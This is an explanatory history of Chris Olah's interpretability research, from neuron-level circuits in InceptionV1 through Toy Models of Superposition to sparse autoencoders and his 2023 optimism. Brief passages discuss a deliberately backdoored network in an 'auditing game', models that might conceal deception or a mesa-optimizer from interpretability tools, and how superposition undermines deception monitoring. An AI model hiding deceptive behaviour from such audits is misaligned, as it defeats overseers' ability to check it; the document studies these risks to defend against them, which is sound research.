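# Chris Olah on superposition: from neuron-level circuits to renewed optimism about interpretability

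## Reading a vision network neuron by neuron, 2018 to 2021

Chris Olah is a machine learning researcher who has spent most of his career trying to understand what happens inside neural networks, first at Google Brain, then at OpenAI, and then at Anthropic, an AI company he co-founded. By 2022 his main worry was superposition, the packing of more concepts into a network than it has neurons. In October 2023 he announced that he had become very optimistic about interpretability, because he now saw superposition as an engineering problem. Both views grew out of work he and his colleagues began in 2018, when they started reading an image network one neuron at a time.

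### What there is to read

A neural network repeats simple arithmetic many times, using units called neurons that are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. For inputs x, weights w and constant b, the neuron's activation is max(0, w·x + b). Training adjusts the weights slightly, example after example, until the network's answers are good. The result is a very long list of numbers with no explanation of what they do.

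For each image, a layer of n neurons produces n activations, which can be pictured as a point in n-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of the neurons. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with a weight of one on itself and zero on all the others. Olah's programme later got stuck on the question of whether a network's concepts line up with single neurons or with other directions.

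The field now called mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the algorithms a network has learned from its weights and activations. The safety argument for it starts from the limits of testing. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), an interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Olah pointed out that tests cover only the situations somebody thought to test. A system might also do the right thing for a bad reason, for instance because it has learned to win reward from people and helping them happens to earn it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that behaviour is poor evidence about deception in particular, and compared relying on it to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

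The safety researcher Evan Hubinger described Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), cautioning that this was his own interpretation. Olah ranked auditing as the most important use of interpretability. Developers would look inside a system before releasing it, and if it had learned something dangerous, they would discard it and try again. Olah's team at OpenAI practised with an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it labelled pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and a colleague had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools.

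Unlike many others in AI safety, Olah believed that very strong interpretability was possible. He thought someone willing to inspect every neuron could translate a whole network into code that people could follow, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. He also expected this to get easier as models improved, at least up to roughly human level, because stronger image networks seemed to him to have crisper concepts than weaker ones.

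### The Clarity team and its three claims

Olah's group at OpenAI, the Clarity team, included Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh, Ludwig Schubert and Michael Petrov. It spent most of its effort on one network, InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into categories. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, few enough that the team could hope to study them all. In his conference slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of them quite well, with around 80% coverage in the early layers.

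In *Zoom In* (March 2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues set out what they thought they had learned in three claims. They modelled these on the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. The comparison was a deliberate hedge, because they wanted to state a strong version of their view even if part of it proved wrong.

They claimed that the basic units of a network are features, which correspond to directions and which people can rigorously study and understand. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. They also claimed that weights join features into circuits, which people can understand too. Their third claim, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different models that do different tasks.

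Olah and his colleagues had only limited evidence for universality, which they called "anecdotal". They had found curve detectors and one other family of low-level features in four well-known image networks, and a couple of low-level features in models trained on pictures of places instead of the usual ImageNet collection. Nobody had yet done the layer-by-layer comparison of weights needed to test the claim properly. They thought circuits research would survive if universality failed, but that researchers might have to limit it to a few important models. A year later, in the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah made the claim much more strongly, saying that different networks were "literally learning the same weights".

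The case for features and circuits was much stronger. One circuit in InceptionV1 recognises dog heads whichever way they face. It has two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right, and each inhibits the other over several layers before a final set of neurons responds to either. This is more sophisticated than responding to any jumble of fur, eyes and snout. The team also found neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smoothness on the other, which helps detect the edge of an object against a blurred background. Olah had never heard anyone predict these neurons, which counts against the suspicion that interpretability researchers find only what they look for.

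### Ten curve detectors

The main example was a family of ten neurons in an early layer, each of which responds to curves at its own orientation. Curves were a tactical choice because they lie between edges and more complex features such as ears or faces. Everyone accepted that networks detect edges, but many researchers doubted that they contain neurons for ears or faces, and some had argued that networks mostly respond to texture. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied the family in every way they could think of, with much of the work on a single neuron, 3b:379.

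Feature visualization starts from a noisy image and gradually adjusts the pixels to maximize a neuron's activation. For the curve neurons it produced curves every time, even when the researchers set the procedure to favor varied images. Everything in the image is there because it raised the activation, so the method gives evidence of causation, not just correlation. It doesn't show how the neuron behaves at weaker, more ordinary levels of activity.

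The team also tested neuron 3b:379 on real photographs. It fires in about 11% of cases, and very rarely fires strongly. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong orientation and images with no curve. His labels separated cleanly by how strongly the neuron had fired. But many of the images that activated 3b:379 most were clocks, and a clock detector would have responded to them too. To see what in an image drove the neuron, the researchers multiplied the activity of the previous layer by the connecting weights. This showed that the neuron was responding to the curves, and it revealed faint curves in many images where Cammarata had seen none.

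The weak activations correspond less clearly to curves. When the team weighted each activation by its size, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's expected output. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, which is plausible given the faint curves, but 45% is a large share to explain that way.

Artificial drawings let the researchers vary one thing at a time. Simple drawn curves could raise a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference, and sharp angles excited the neurons less than rounded ones. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron stopped firing as its neighbour started, which showed them that the ten neurons formed a family. The drawings also revealed a weakness, since barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could change an activation by several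 standard deviations.

These tests treat the neuron more or less from the outside, while its weights show how it works. In an image network a copy of each neuron sits at every position, so the link between two neurons is a small grid of weights, here five by five, with one weight for each relative position. Between an early curve detector and a later one of the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid trace a curve. The later neuron adds up evidence for a matching piece of arc at each point along that curve, and early detectors of the opposite orientation count against it. The neurons in the next layer that draw on the curve detectors are the kind one would hope to find, such as detectors of circles and spirals. Nobody had worked out the role of the long tail of smaller weights.

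In the most demanding test, Olah wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network, hundreds of neurons over five layers, according to the algorithm the team believed it had identified. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) found in *Curve Circuits* that the handmade neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. So the algorithm is enough to detect curves in much the way InceptionV1 does. But Olah and colleagues conceded that their tests could not fully rule out that the original neurons also do something else on rare occasions.

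This is strong evidence that at least some neurons mean something, but the work was slow. The team had expected the curve family to take a week, but it took months.

### Cats, cars and the first sight of superposition

The method works on curve detectors because each seems to respond to one thing, but *Zoom In* acknowledged that many neurons do not. Neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization yields whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared feature. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Researchers had run into the problem well before *Zoom In*. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces the modern discussion to work such as that of Szegedy and colleagues, who reported in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret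 than random combinations of neurons.

Polysemantic neurons cause the most trouble when researchers try to read circuits. If two neurons each have one meaning, the weight between them can be read as a claim that can be checked, for example that a wheel low in the window is evidence for a car. If each neuron has five meanings, the single weight stands for 5 × 5 = 25 connections, and its value doesn't show which of them matter to the network's behaviour and which are side effects.

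A circuit for cars suggested where polysemantic neurons come from. A middle layer of InceptionV1 contains a clean car detector, which responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues expected to find another in the next layer, but the weights instead spread the car signal over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. The clean car neuron showed that the network could already tell cars from dogs, so they concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", and named the phenomenon superposition.

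They believed that the network mixed features because doing so saves neurons, though this was an interpretation of one circuit. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many almost perpendicular ones, so a layer that tolerates a little overlap can represent more features than it has neurons. A later layer can then recover whether a picture contained a car or a dog, as long as the two don't appear together.

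They also suggested that it might be possible to "unfold" a network, converting it into a larger one in which every polysemantic neuron has become several pure features, or to train networks that never form such neurons. Neither method existed yet. In his conference slides of the same year, Olah listed what he did not know: how common polysemantic neurons are, how to detect them without a person inspecting each one, and whether there are "hidden features" that nobody ever sees because they are always small parts of many neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) confirmed that hidden features exist by applying a later technique to the same early layers and finding additional curve detectors that the months-long neuron-by-neuron study had missed.

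Olah's group already had the idea of superposition while it was studying individual neurons. In its March 2020 essay, the group named superposition, gave the geometric argument for it and hoped to find a solution. It also defined features as directions and treated single neurons as the convenient case. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern idea of superposition to earlier studies by Arora and colleagues, and by Goh, of embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks use to represent words and other inputs. After 2020, the group revised its estimate of how much superposition mattered.

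### Reception, and the move to language models

Hubinger welcomed *Zoom In* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. He valued it for making concrete, testable claims that others might build a field on.

The comments were more mixed. One reader worried that researchers would become very good at telling stories about 95% of a network's weights while the other 5% hid something important, such as deception or a "mesa-optimizer", a search process inside the network that pursues its own goal. Someone replied that something so large would stay hidden only if the model were concealing it, and that interpretability tools could steer training away from deception before a model got that far. Another commenter countered that an important computation might be hard to untangle even without concealment. Someone else proposed rebuilding the part one understands as a separate program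 and measuring how much performance drops. One commenter also pointed out that very deep networks work extremely well while altering their data only slightly at each layer, which looked to them more like gradual massaging than a series of legible steps.

The worry about the last 5% was, if anything, too optimistic, because by Olah's count that year the team understood about 30% of the neurons in one modest image classifier.

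Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and joined several colleagues in starting Anthropic. In the 80,000 Hours interview he called scale the main downside of circuits, because the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. But he was still optimistic. Symmetry had already simplified the curve circuit fifty-fold, because detectors that are rotated copies of one another only need to be explained once. He also still expected stronger models to be cleaner inside, and agreed that polysemantic neurons probably arise in part because weaker models have limited capacity. His last work at OpenAI had been encouraging in this respect. In CLIP, a newer model that matches images with captions, his team had found a neuron that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name.

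Language models were harder to interpret. Amodei recalls that the new group quickly found mechanisms for copying text and matching sequences, along with some neurons that had clear meanings, but the vast majority of neurons were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". Reading single neurons therefore mostly did not work in these models. This was not a clean test of Olah's expectation, because language models differ from InceptionV1 in much more than strength.

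## How superposition works and why it became the main worry, 2022 to mid-2023

In 2020 superposition was a guess about one circuit, in which a car signal seemed to spread over dog neurons. Researchers couldn't check it directly because they had no list of the features a real network represents. Olah suggested training a small, artificial network whose features the researchers chose themselves. Nelson Elhage, a colleague at Anthropic, ran the first experiments, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues published the results in *Toy Models of Superposition* in September 2022.

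### Features as directions

The paper starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a layer's activations break down into features people can understand separately, and that each feature has its own direction. If two features are active with strengths x₁ and x₂, the layer's activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the features' directions. Only this step from features to activations has to be linear, so a feature can still be a very complicated function of the image or text.

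There are decent reasons to expect this. If a feature has a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it up in a single step. Researchers had also found arithmetic patterns in word embeddings, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" giving roughly "queen". *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, an explainer by a reader of the paper, describes how the hypothesis could fail. A small activation of some neuron might mean a cat and a large one a dog, so the two features would share a direction and differ only in size.

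A later experiment supported the hypothesis. Researchers had trained a language model on moves from the board game Othello and shown that it represented the state of the board. But a linear probe, which looks for one direction per fact, could not recover which squares were black and which were white. Olah argued that the network might be using different features. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who had come to the same idea independently, found that a linear probe works well if it looks for "my colour" and "opponent's colour" instead. This is good evidence because the prediction went against the data available at the time. The episode also shows that the hypothesis is hard to disprove, since any apparent failure might mean that somebody looked for the wrong features.

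Nobody had precisely defined a feature, either. Elhage and colleagues used the term for a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and admitted that this definition was slightly circular. They didn't want to require that people understand the property, because a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on chemistry nobody has worked out yet. The toy model avoids this difficulty because the researchers choose the features themselves.

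### The toy model

Each input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into a shorter list h of m numbers and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second step uses the transpose of W because this would recover the input exactly if the directions were perpendicular and of length one. The constants b let the network output an average value for a feature it has dropped. When they are negative, they also remove small amounts of interference.

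Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In the main demonstration, a network had to represent 20 features in 5 dimensions, and each feature was 70% as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and dropped the other fifteen, however sparse the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as the features were always active. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them. At first the less important features shared dimensions in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, while the most important features still had their own. At high sparsity, every feature was in superposition.

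The reason a linear network never does this is visible in its loss, which (for slightly simplified data) behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is the loss from interference, which grows whenever two directions overlap, and in a linear network it always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. The ReLU makes half of this interference harmless. If only one feature is active and it pushes another feature's output below zero, the ReLU sets that output to zero, the correct value, which is why opposite pairs appear first.

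The following example of the trade-off was calculated for this report and does not come from the paper. There are two equally important features and one dimension in which to represent them. Each feature is active with probability p and, when active, has a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

Suppose the network gives the dimension to the first feature and always outputs the average, p/2, for the second. The first feature has no error, and the expected error on the second is its variance, p/3 − p²/4.

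If the two features share the dimension with weights +1 and −1 and no bias, the network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and outputs ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. Both outputs are exactly right unless both features are active, which happens with probability p². Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two feature values, and the expected loss is p²/3.

| Probability p that a feature is active | One feature keeps the dimension | The two features share it |
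|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Sharing is much worse when both features are always active, but about nine times better when each is active a tenth of the time. The two options are equally good when each feature is active with probability p = 4/7.

At that crossing, the better set of weights jumps directly from (1, 0) to (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with ice and water. To look for it, they trained ten tiny networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and relative importance, and found sharp boundaries roughly where their calculations predicted.

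Several outside groups reproduced the basic results, including researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, leaving out the bias. He found that some transitions are smooth, and that the paper had missed an arrangement in which both features get the same weight of about 0.71 and the network can't distinguish them. In the example above, this arrangement has exactly the same loss as keeping one feature and guessing the other, so it doesn't change the comparison. The theory is still incomplete for larger cases. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), researchers have an exact solution for a simplified, quadratic version of the toy model but still have to measure the boundaries of the original.

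### Pentagons, capacity and computation

When all features were equally important, they settled into regular shapes. The team trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. A feature in an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = ½ of a dimension. The measured values clustered at ½ and a few other fractions, such as ¾ for four features arranged as a tetrahedron, ⅔ for triangles and ⅖ for pentagons. These arrangements resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, known in chemistry, of how points that repel one another spread out over a sphere. Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly a quirk of the toy model.

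Real features are not independent and equally important, so the experiments with related features may matter more. In those experiments, the models gave perpendicular directions to features that always appeared together, when there was room, and opposite directions to features that never appeared together. This fits how InceptionV1 mixes cars with dogs.

Counting the almost perpendicular directions in a layer can give a misleading estimate of how many features it can hold, because the limit also depends on how many features are active at once. If k of n features are active, results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals, imply that a layer needs at least on the order of k·log(n/k) dimensions. If each feature has a fixed chance of being active, k grows in proportion to n, so the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The multiplier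 can still be very large when each feature is rarely active. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that a layer can store and access exponentially many features. This is compatible with the compressed sensing limit because the result assumes that only a small number of features are active for any given text.

Superposition can affect a network's calculations as well as its storage. In another experiment, a network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features. The straightforward method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. Each neuron worked on a single feature when the features were dense, but as they became sparser, neurons began to handle several at once, and the network still computed useful approximations.

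At intermediate sparsity, clean and polysemantic neurons formed side by side, as they do in InceptionV1. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Someone who looked only at such a neuron's strongest activations would conclude that it had a single meaning.

### How far the result carries over

The toy model showed that training can produce superposition, but not that superposition explains the polysemantic neurons in real networks. Olah and his coauthors wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition to carry over, along with the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, but were much less sure about the geometry. As evidence, they pointed out that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than the edges detected in early layers.

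That is encouraging but weak evidence, since researchers knew about the pattern before they built the model. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three reasons besides superposition that neurons can be polysemantic: the features may be perpendicular but not line up with the neurons, the network may not store them as directions, or its representation may not consist of separate features at all. In 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reported that nobody had yet measured how much of the superposition in a trained model comes from a shortage of dimensions and how much from incidental effects.

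### What superposition does to the circuits programme

Polysemantic neurons had already made weights hard to read. If superposition is the cause, choosing different axes for the layer doesn't help, because there are more features than axes. Researchers also can't find features one at a time, subtracting each one's direction before looking for the next, because each subtraction would remove part of other features. Even simple monitoring, such as comparing a model's activations with those from known examples of deception, becomes unreliable, because unrelated features overlap and could produce a close match.

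The larger problem was safety. Developers want to be able to say that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone, even in untested situations. Elhage and Amodei thought the most promising route was "enumerative safety", listing every feature in the model and then making a claim that covers all of them. If each neuron represented one feature, the list of neurons would be the list of features. With superposition, nobody has that list or knows how long it should be.

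A model that understands the world needs some representation of deception, if only to recognize it in others, so researchers can't realistically expect to find no such feature. Elhage and colleagues hoped to show instead that none of the features for deceptive behaviour take part in certain circuits. Researchers would need readable weights as well as a complete list of features to show this.

### Three ways out

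*Toy Models* counts anything that produces the full list of a model's features as a solution to superposition, and it considers three approaches. One is to train models without superposition. This is easy in the toy model, where penalizing the size of the hidden activations removes superposition but increases the error. Olah and his co-authors expected a large loss of performance in language models. These models know about people as obscure as the co-authors themselves, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and superposition stores such rare features with the least added error.

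They saw a possible way to avoid superposition, because models are really limited by computing power rather than by the number of neurons. A mixture-of-experts model runs only some blocks of its neurons on each input. A model that skipped all its inactive neurons might have enough computing power to give each feature its own neuron.

Anthropic had already tried this approach once. In June 2022 Elhage, Hume and colleagues described a new activation function in *Softmax Linear Units*. They had found that the difficulty of interpreting the ordinary neuron layers of language models was "a major blocker to further progress". The function multiplies each number in a layer by its softmax, a share between 0 and 1 that is larger for larger numbers. The shares across the layer add up to 1. A strong signal on one neuron barely changes, so (4, 0, 0, 0) stays at about (4, 0, 0, 0). A signal spread evenly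 over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This favors putting each feature on its own neuron during training.

It seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. The team restored the performance by adding layer normalization, which rescales the activations. To test interpretability, three authors spent a minute or two on each of 60 neurons from every model, without knowing which kind of model it came from. They judged whether one idea explained at least 80% of the neuron's strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons passed, compared with about 35% in ordinary models. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

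Unfortunately, the normalization also seemed to allow superposition again. It enlarges the faint, spread-out signals that the new function has shrunk, so features could survive in activations too small to notice. One author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right" and found many more unrelated weak activations after the normalization than before it. The test was informal and unblinded, but the result fits this explanation. The team later also lost confidence in its measure of success, because a neuron can seem to respond to one thing when it fires strongly and still be polysemantic when it fires less strongly.

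The failure gave Olah's team what it considered the first real, though circumstantial, evidence that language models rely on superposition, because performance fell when the team suppressed superposition and recovered when it could return. This also suggested that removing superposition would substantially reduce performance.

The opposite approach is to leave the model alone and work out the hidden directions afterwards, as sparse autoencoders do. This can't hurt the model's performance, but Elhage and colleagues expected it to be hard. Nobody knows in advance how many features to look for. For a large language model, the data would cover millions of neurons over billions of tokens, and the search might have to allow for a thousand or more times as many features as neurons. They called this "a major engineering challenge", of a different kind from the ones AI companies were set up to solve.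 Training would also no longer help, because the superposition is already there.

A hybrid approach would reduce superposition somewhat during training and decode the rest later. The first small reduction should barely increase the model's error, because training settles on the amount of superposition that minimizes error, and error changes very little near its minimum.

"Toy Models of Superposition" says that all three approaches should work on toy models but look very difficult for modern language models. It finds some hope in the phase changes, which suggest that a model might have a regime with no superposition, so it could be possible to eliminate superposition completely. That hope depends on one of the toy model's less certain lessons.

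### "I am very worried about superposition"

In February 2023, Olah told other researchers in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, that much of the field's success would "rise and fall on whether we can make progress on" superposition. Without a solution, he said, there would always be "the potential for unknown behaviors to just sort of suddenly occur", because a feature that is almost never active could change what the model does when it activates.

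Olah's "spiritual North Star" was to be able to say that a model will never deliberately do some harmful thing in any situation. He saw two obstacles, superposition and the size of modern models, and superposition worried him more: "I am very worried about superposition. I am more optimistic about scalability." In 2021, by contrast, he had called scale the main downside of circuits.

He also explained why superposition is worse in language models than in vision models. A single photograph contains many vertical edges, while Olah guessed that his own name might come up once in a hundred million tokens, or less often. Language models also have far more concepts worth representing, and the importance of those concepts falls off more slowly from one to the next. In the toy model, rare features and a flat importance curve both lead to more superposition. In 2019 Olah had expected networks to become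 cleaner inside as they improved, but when an audience member asked how superposition might change, he said "I have no idea" while discussing sparsity and the importance curve.

Olah's optimism about size depended on solving superposition first. In the early layers of vision models, which seem to have little superposition, related features cluster together and connect mostly to one another. Olah suspected that language models are organized the same way but that superposition hides it, because features interfere with each other least when they overlap with features from unrelated parts of the computation.

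He developed this in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note from May 2023. A model might have millions or billions of features, but people could still understand it if the features came in families, much as they can understand a large database without reading every entry. The ten curve detectors are a simple family, and Anthropic's language models seemed to contain another, of neurons for a particular word in a particular language. If universality also held, work on one model would apply to others. Olah also speculated that models might improve so predictably with size because of the combined effect of many circuits forming one after another.

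Another option was to have AI systems do the interpreting. Olah thought there was a significant chance this would be very important, but he preferred a method people could carry out themselves, partly because he wasn't sure they could trust one AI to audit another. As far as he knew, automated methods would need a solution to superposition too.

Olah described all of this as "almost definitionally extremely speculative and uncertain", and said the safety plan had a significant chance of failing. Most of his evidence came from vision models. He hoped language models had a similar structure, but superposition made this hard to check.

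## The October 2023 experiment and Olah's change of mind

Olah was very optimistic in October 2023, but in May, the month *Interpretability Dreams* came out, his team had little progress to report on superposition in real models. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a set of informal research notes, Trenton Bricken, Joshua Batson and others wrote that their experiments had persuaded them that solutions "won't be extremely low-hanging fruit". They had broken some activations into parts that suggested simple explanations, but they didn't know whether the model actually worked that way or whether this was just a convenient way to view it that hid other features. They planned a larger attempt, which they hoped would either find superposition in a real model or provide serious evidence against the method.

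### Why the team stopped trying to prevent superposition

The team had first hoped to train models without superposition, which would have been useful for research even if they performed badly. Brian Chen tried an extreme version of this, training models whose neurons typically activated one at a time. That rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains this with a model that has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't. Each text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. The model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is always right about A but otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.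 If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because training reduces loss, it pushes the neuron towards firing for two features instead of one.

Superposition is not the only cause of polysemantic neurons, and removing it doesn't make a language model readable. The problem comes from the loss that language models train on. Training an autoencoder to minimize squared error doesn't encourage polysemanticity in the same way, which is one reason the team decided to leave the model unchanged and decode its activations after training.

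### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first. The researchers run the language model on a lot of text and record a layer's activations at each token as a list x of n numbers. The autoencoder has m directions to work with, usually many more than n. Its encoder computes how active each direction is:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

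Each row of Wₑ looks for one pattern in the activations. If the matching entry of bₑ is negative, it acts as a threshold, and weaker matches come out as zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

x′ = W_d f + b_d

The columns of W_d are the learned directions, which together make up the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its entry in f and adds up the results, starting from a fixed baseline b_d. Training minimizes

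L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total activity in f, whose weight λ the researchers choose. With more directions than neurons, there are many ways to rebuild the same activations, most of them meaningless. The penalty favors reconstructions that use few directions.

The penalty depends on the size of the entries, not their number, but it still sets small entries to exactly zero. Suppose the activations contain a single direction with strength a, and the autoencoder gives it an entry f. The loss is then (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. Strong entries therefore come out slightly too small. The directions all have length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making its directions longer and its entries smaller.

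Bricken and colleagues chose the autoencoder over more powerful methods of dictionary learning partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model can't access, whereas an encoder does roughly what one of the model's own layers could do. In May, Tom Henighan and Olah had still been concerned that sparse autoencoders were "more fragile and sensitive to hyperparameters", the settings researchers choose before training. It helped to use much more training data and to restart directions that had stopped activating, pointing them at examples the autoencoder was rebuilding badly.

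### One feature through all its tests

The team studied what it called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". It was a transformer, the standard design for language models. It had one attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by one layer of 512 neurons, and was trained on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. The autoencoders were trained on 8 billion lists of activations, and their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 directions. Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 directions.

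One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this feature. The share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where it is strongly active. The feature misses some Arabic, including several instances of the prefix "al-", but a different Arabic feature fires on those. Over 40 million tokens, the first feature's activity correlates at 0.74 with a simple score for Arabic text.

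When the researchers removed the feature's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held the feature at its maximum, the model wrote Arabic, even after a prompt that counted from one to ten. This is better evidence than the activations alone, because the autoencoder is trained without any information about how the layer's activations affect the model's output. Features that affect the output in sensible ways are probably part of how the model works, not just patterns in the text.

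Inspecting individual neurons would not have revealed this feature. Its direction gives substantial weight to 27 neurons, and the three largest weights are negative. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The team also trained a second copy of the model from a different random start. In that copy, a new autoencoder found an Arabic feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's.

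Bricken and colleagues ran similar tests on features for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. They said they had picked these because a computer can easily check for them. Most features, such as one for text about fantasy games, have no comparable check.

### The typical feature

For a fairer sample, Adam Jermyn rated 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The scale went up to 14 and accounted for how confident and specific his explanation was and whether it fitted both the text and the effect on the output. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he couldn't form a hypothesis. Jermyn looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, which avoided the main flaw in the team's 2022 test of softmax linear units. However, he was an author of the paper and had helped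 write the scale. The ratings also left out 460 of the 4,096 features, about 11%, which never fired or fired extremely rarely.

For a larger test, the team had Anthropic's model Claude write an explanation of each feature and then use it to predict where the feature would fire on new text. Claude did much better on features than on neurons. It also used the explanations to judge which tokens a feature or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

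A good score for explaining when features fire does not by itself show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. In a control experiment, the researchers shuffled the model's weights, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. The median feature from this scrambled model scored higher on Claude's activation test than the median feature from the real one. Many of the scrambled model's features fire on a single token, so they are very easy to explain. The real model scored higher on Jermyn's ratings and on the output test, where the scrambled one was at chance.

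It's also unclear how much of the layer the features capture. When the team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues think these figures are overestimates. They note that the comparison is with a model whose neuron layer has been switched off, and that a much smaller neuron layer trained from scratch can do similarly well. They also expect a long tail of rare features, so the last few percent could take far more features than the first 79%.

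### Features that keep splitting

The dictionary with 512 directions has one base64 feature. The one with 4,096 has three, which at first looked like a bug, but one prefers letters, one prefers digits and one responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 directions has many more. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical writing.

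Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They saw it as an advantage because, if a small dictionary gives a coarse summary of a large one, researchers don't need to know the right number of features in advance. Needing to know that number had been one of the main worries about this approach.

Splitting complicates enumerative safety, because it leaves open whether a complete list of features exists. In May the team had described a test for this. On artificial data, a measure of total information reached its best value when the dictionary had the correct number of features. The team wrote that the same pattern in real data would be significant evidence for "real features". In October Bricken and colleagues reported that the measure didn't track how interpretable the real model's features were, and conceded that the question of the correct number may have no answer.

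### Olah's thread and his reasons

The paper came out on 4 October 2023, and Olah posted a thread about it on X the next day. He wrote that superposition had been by far his greatest worry about mechanistic interpretability a year earlier, but that he was now "very optimistic". He would go as far as calling it "primarily an engineering problem", still hard but with "less fundamental risk". The team's announcement also described the next main obstacle as "engineering rather than science".

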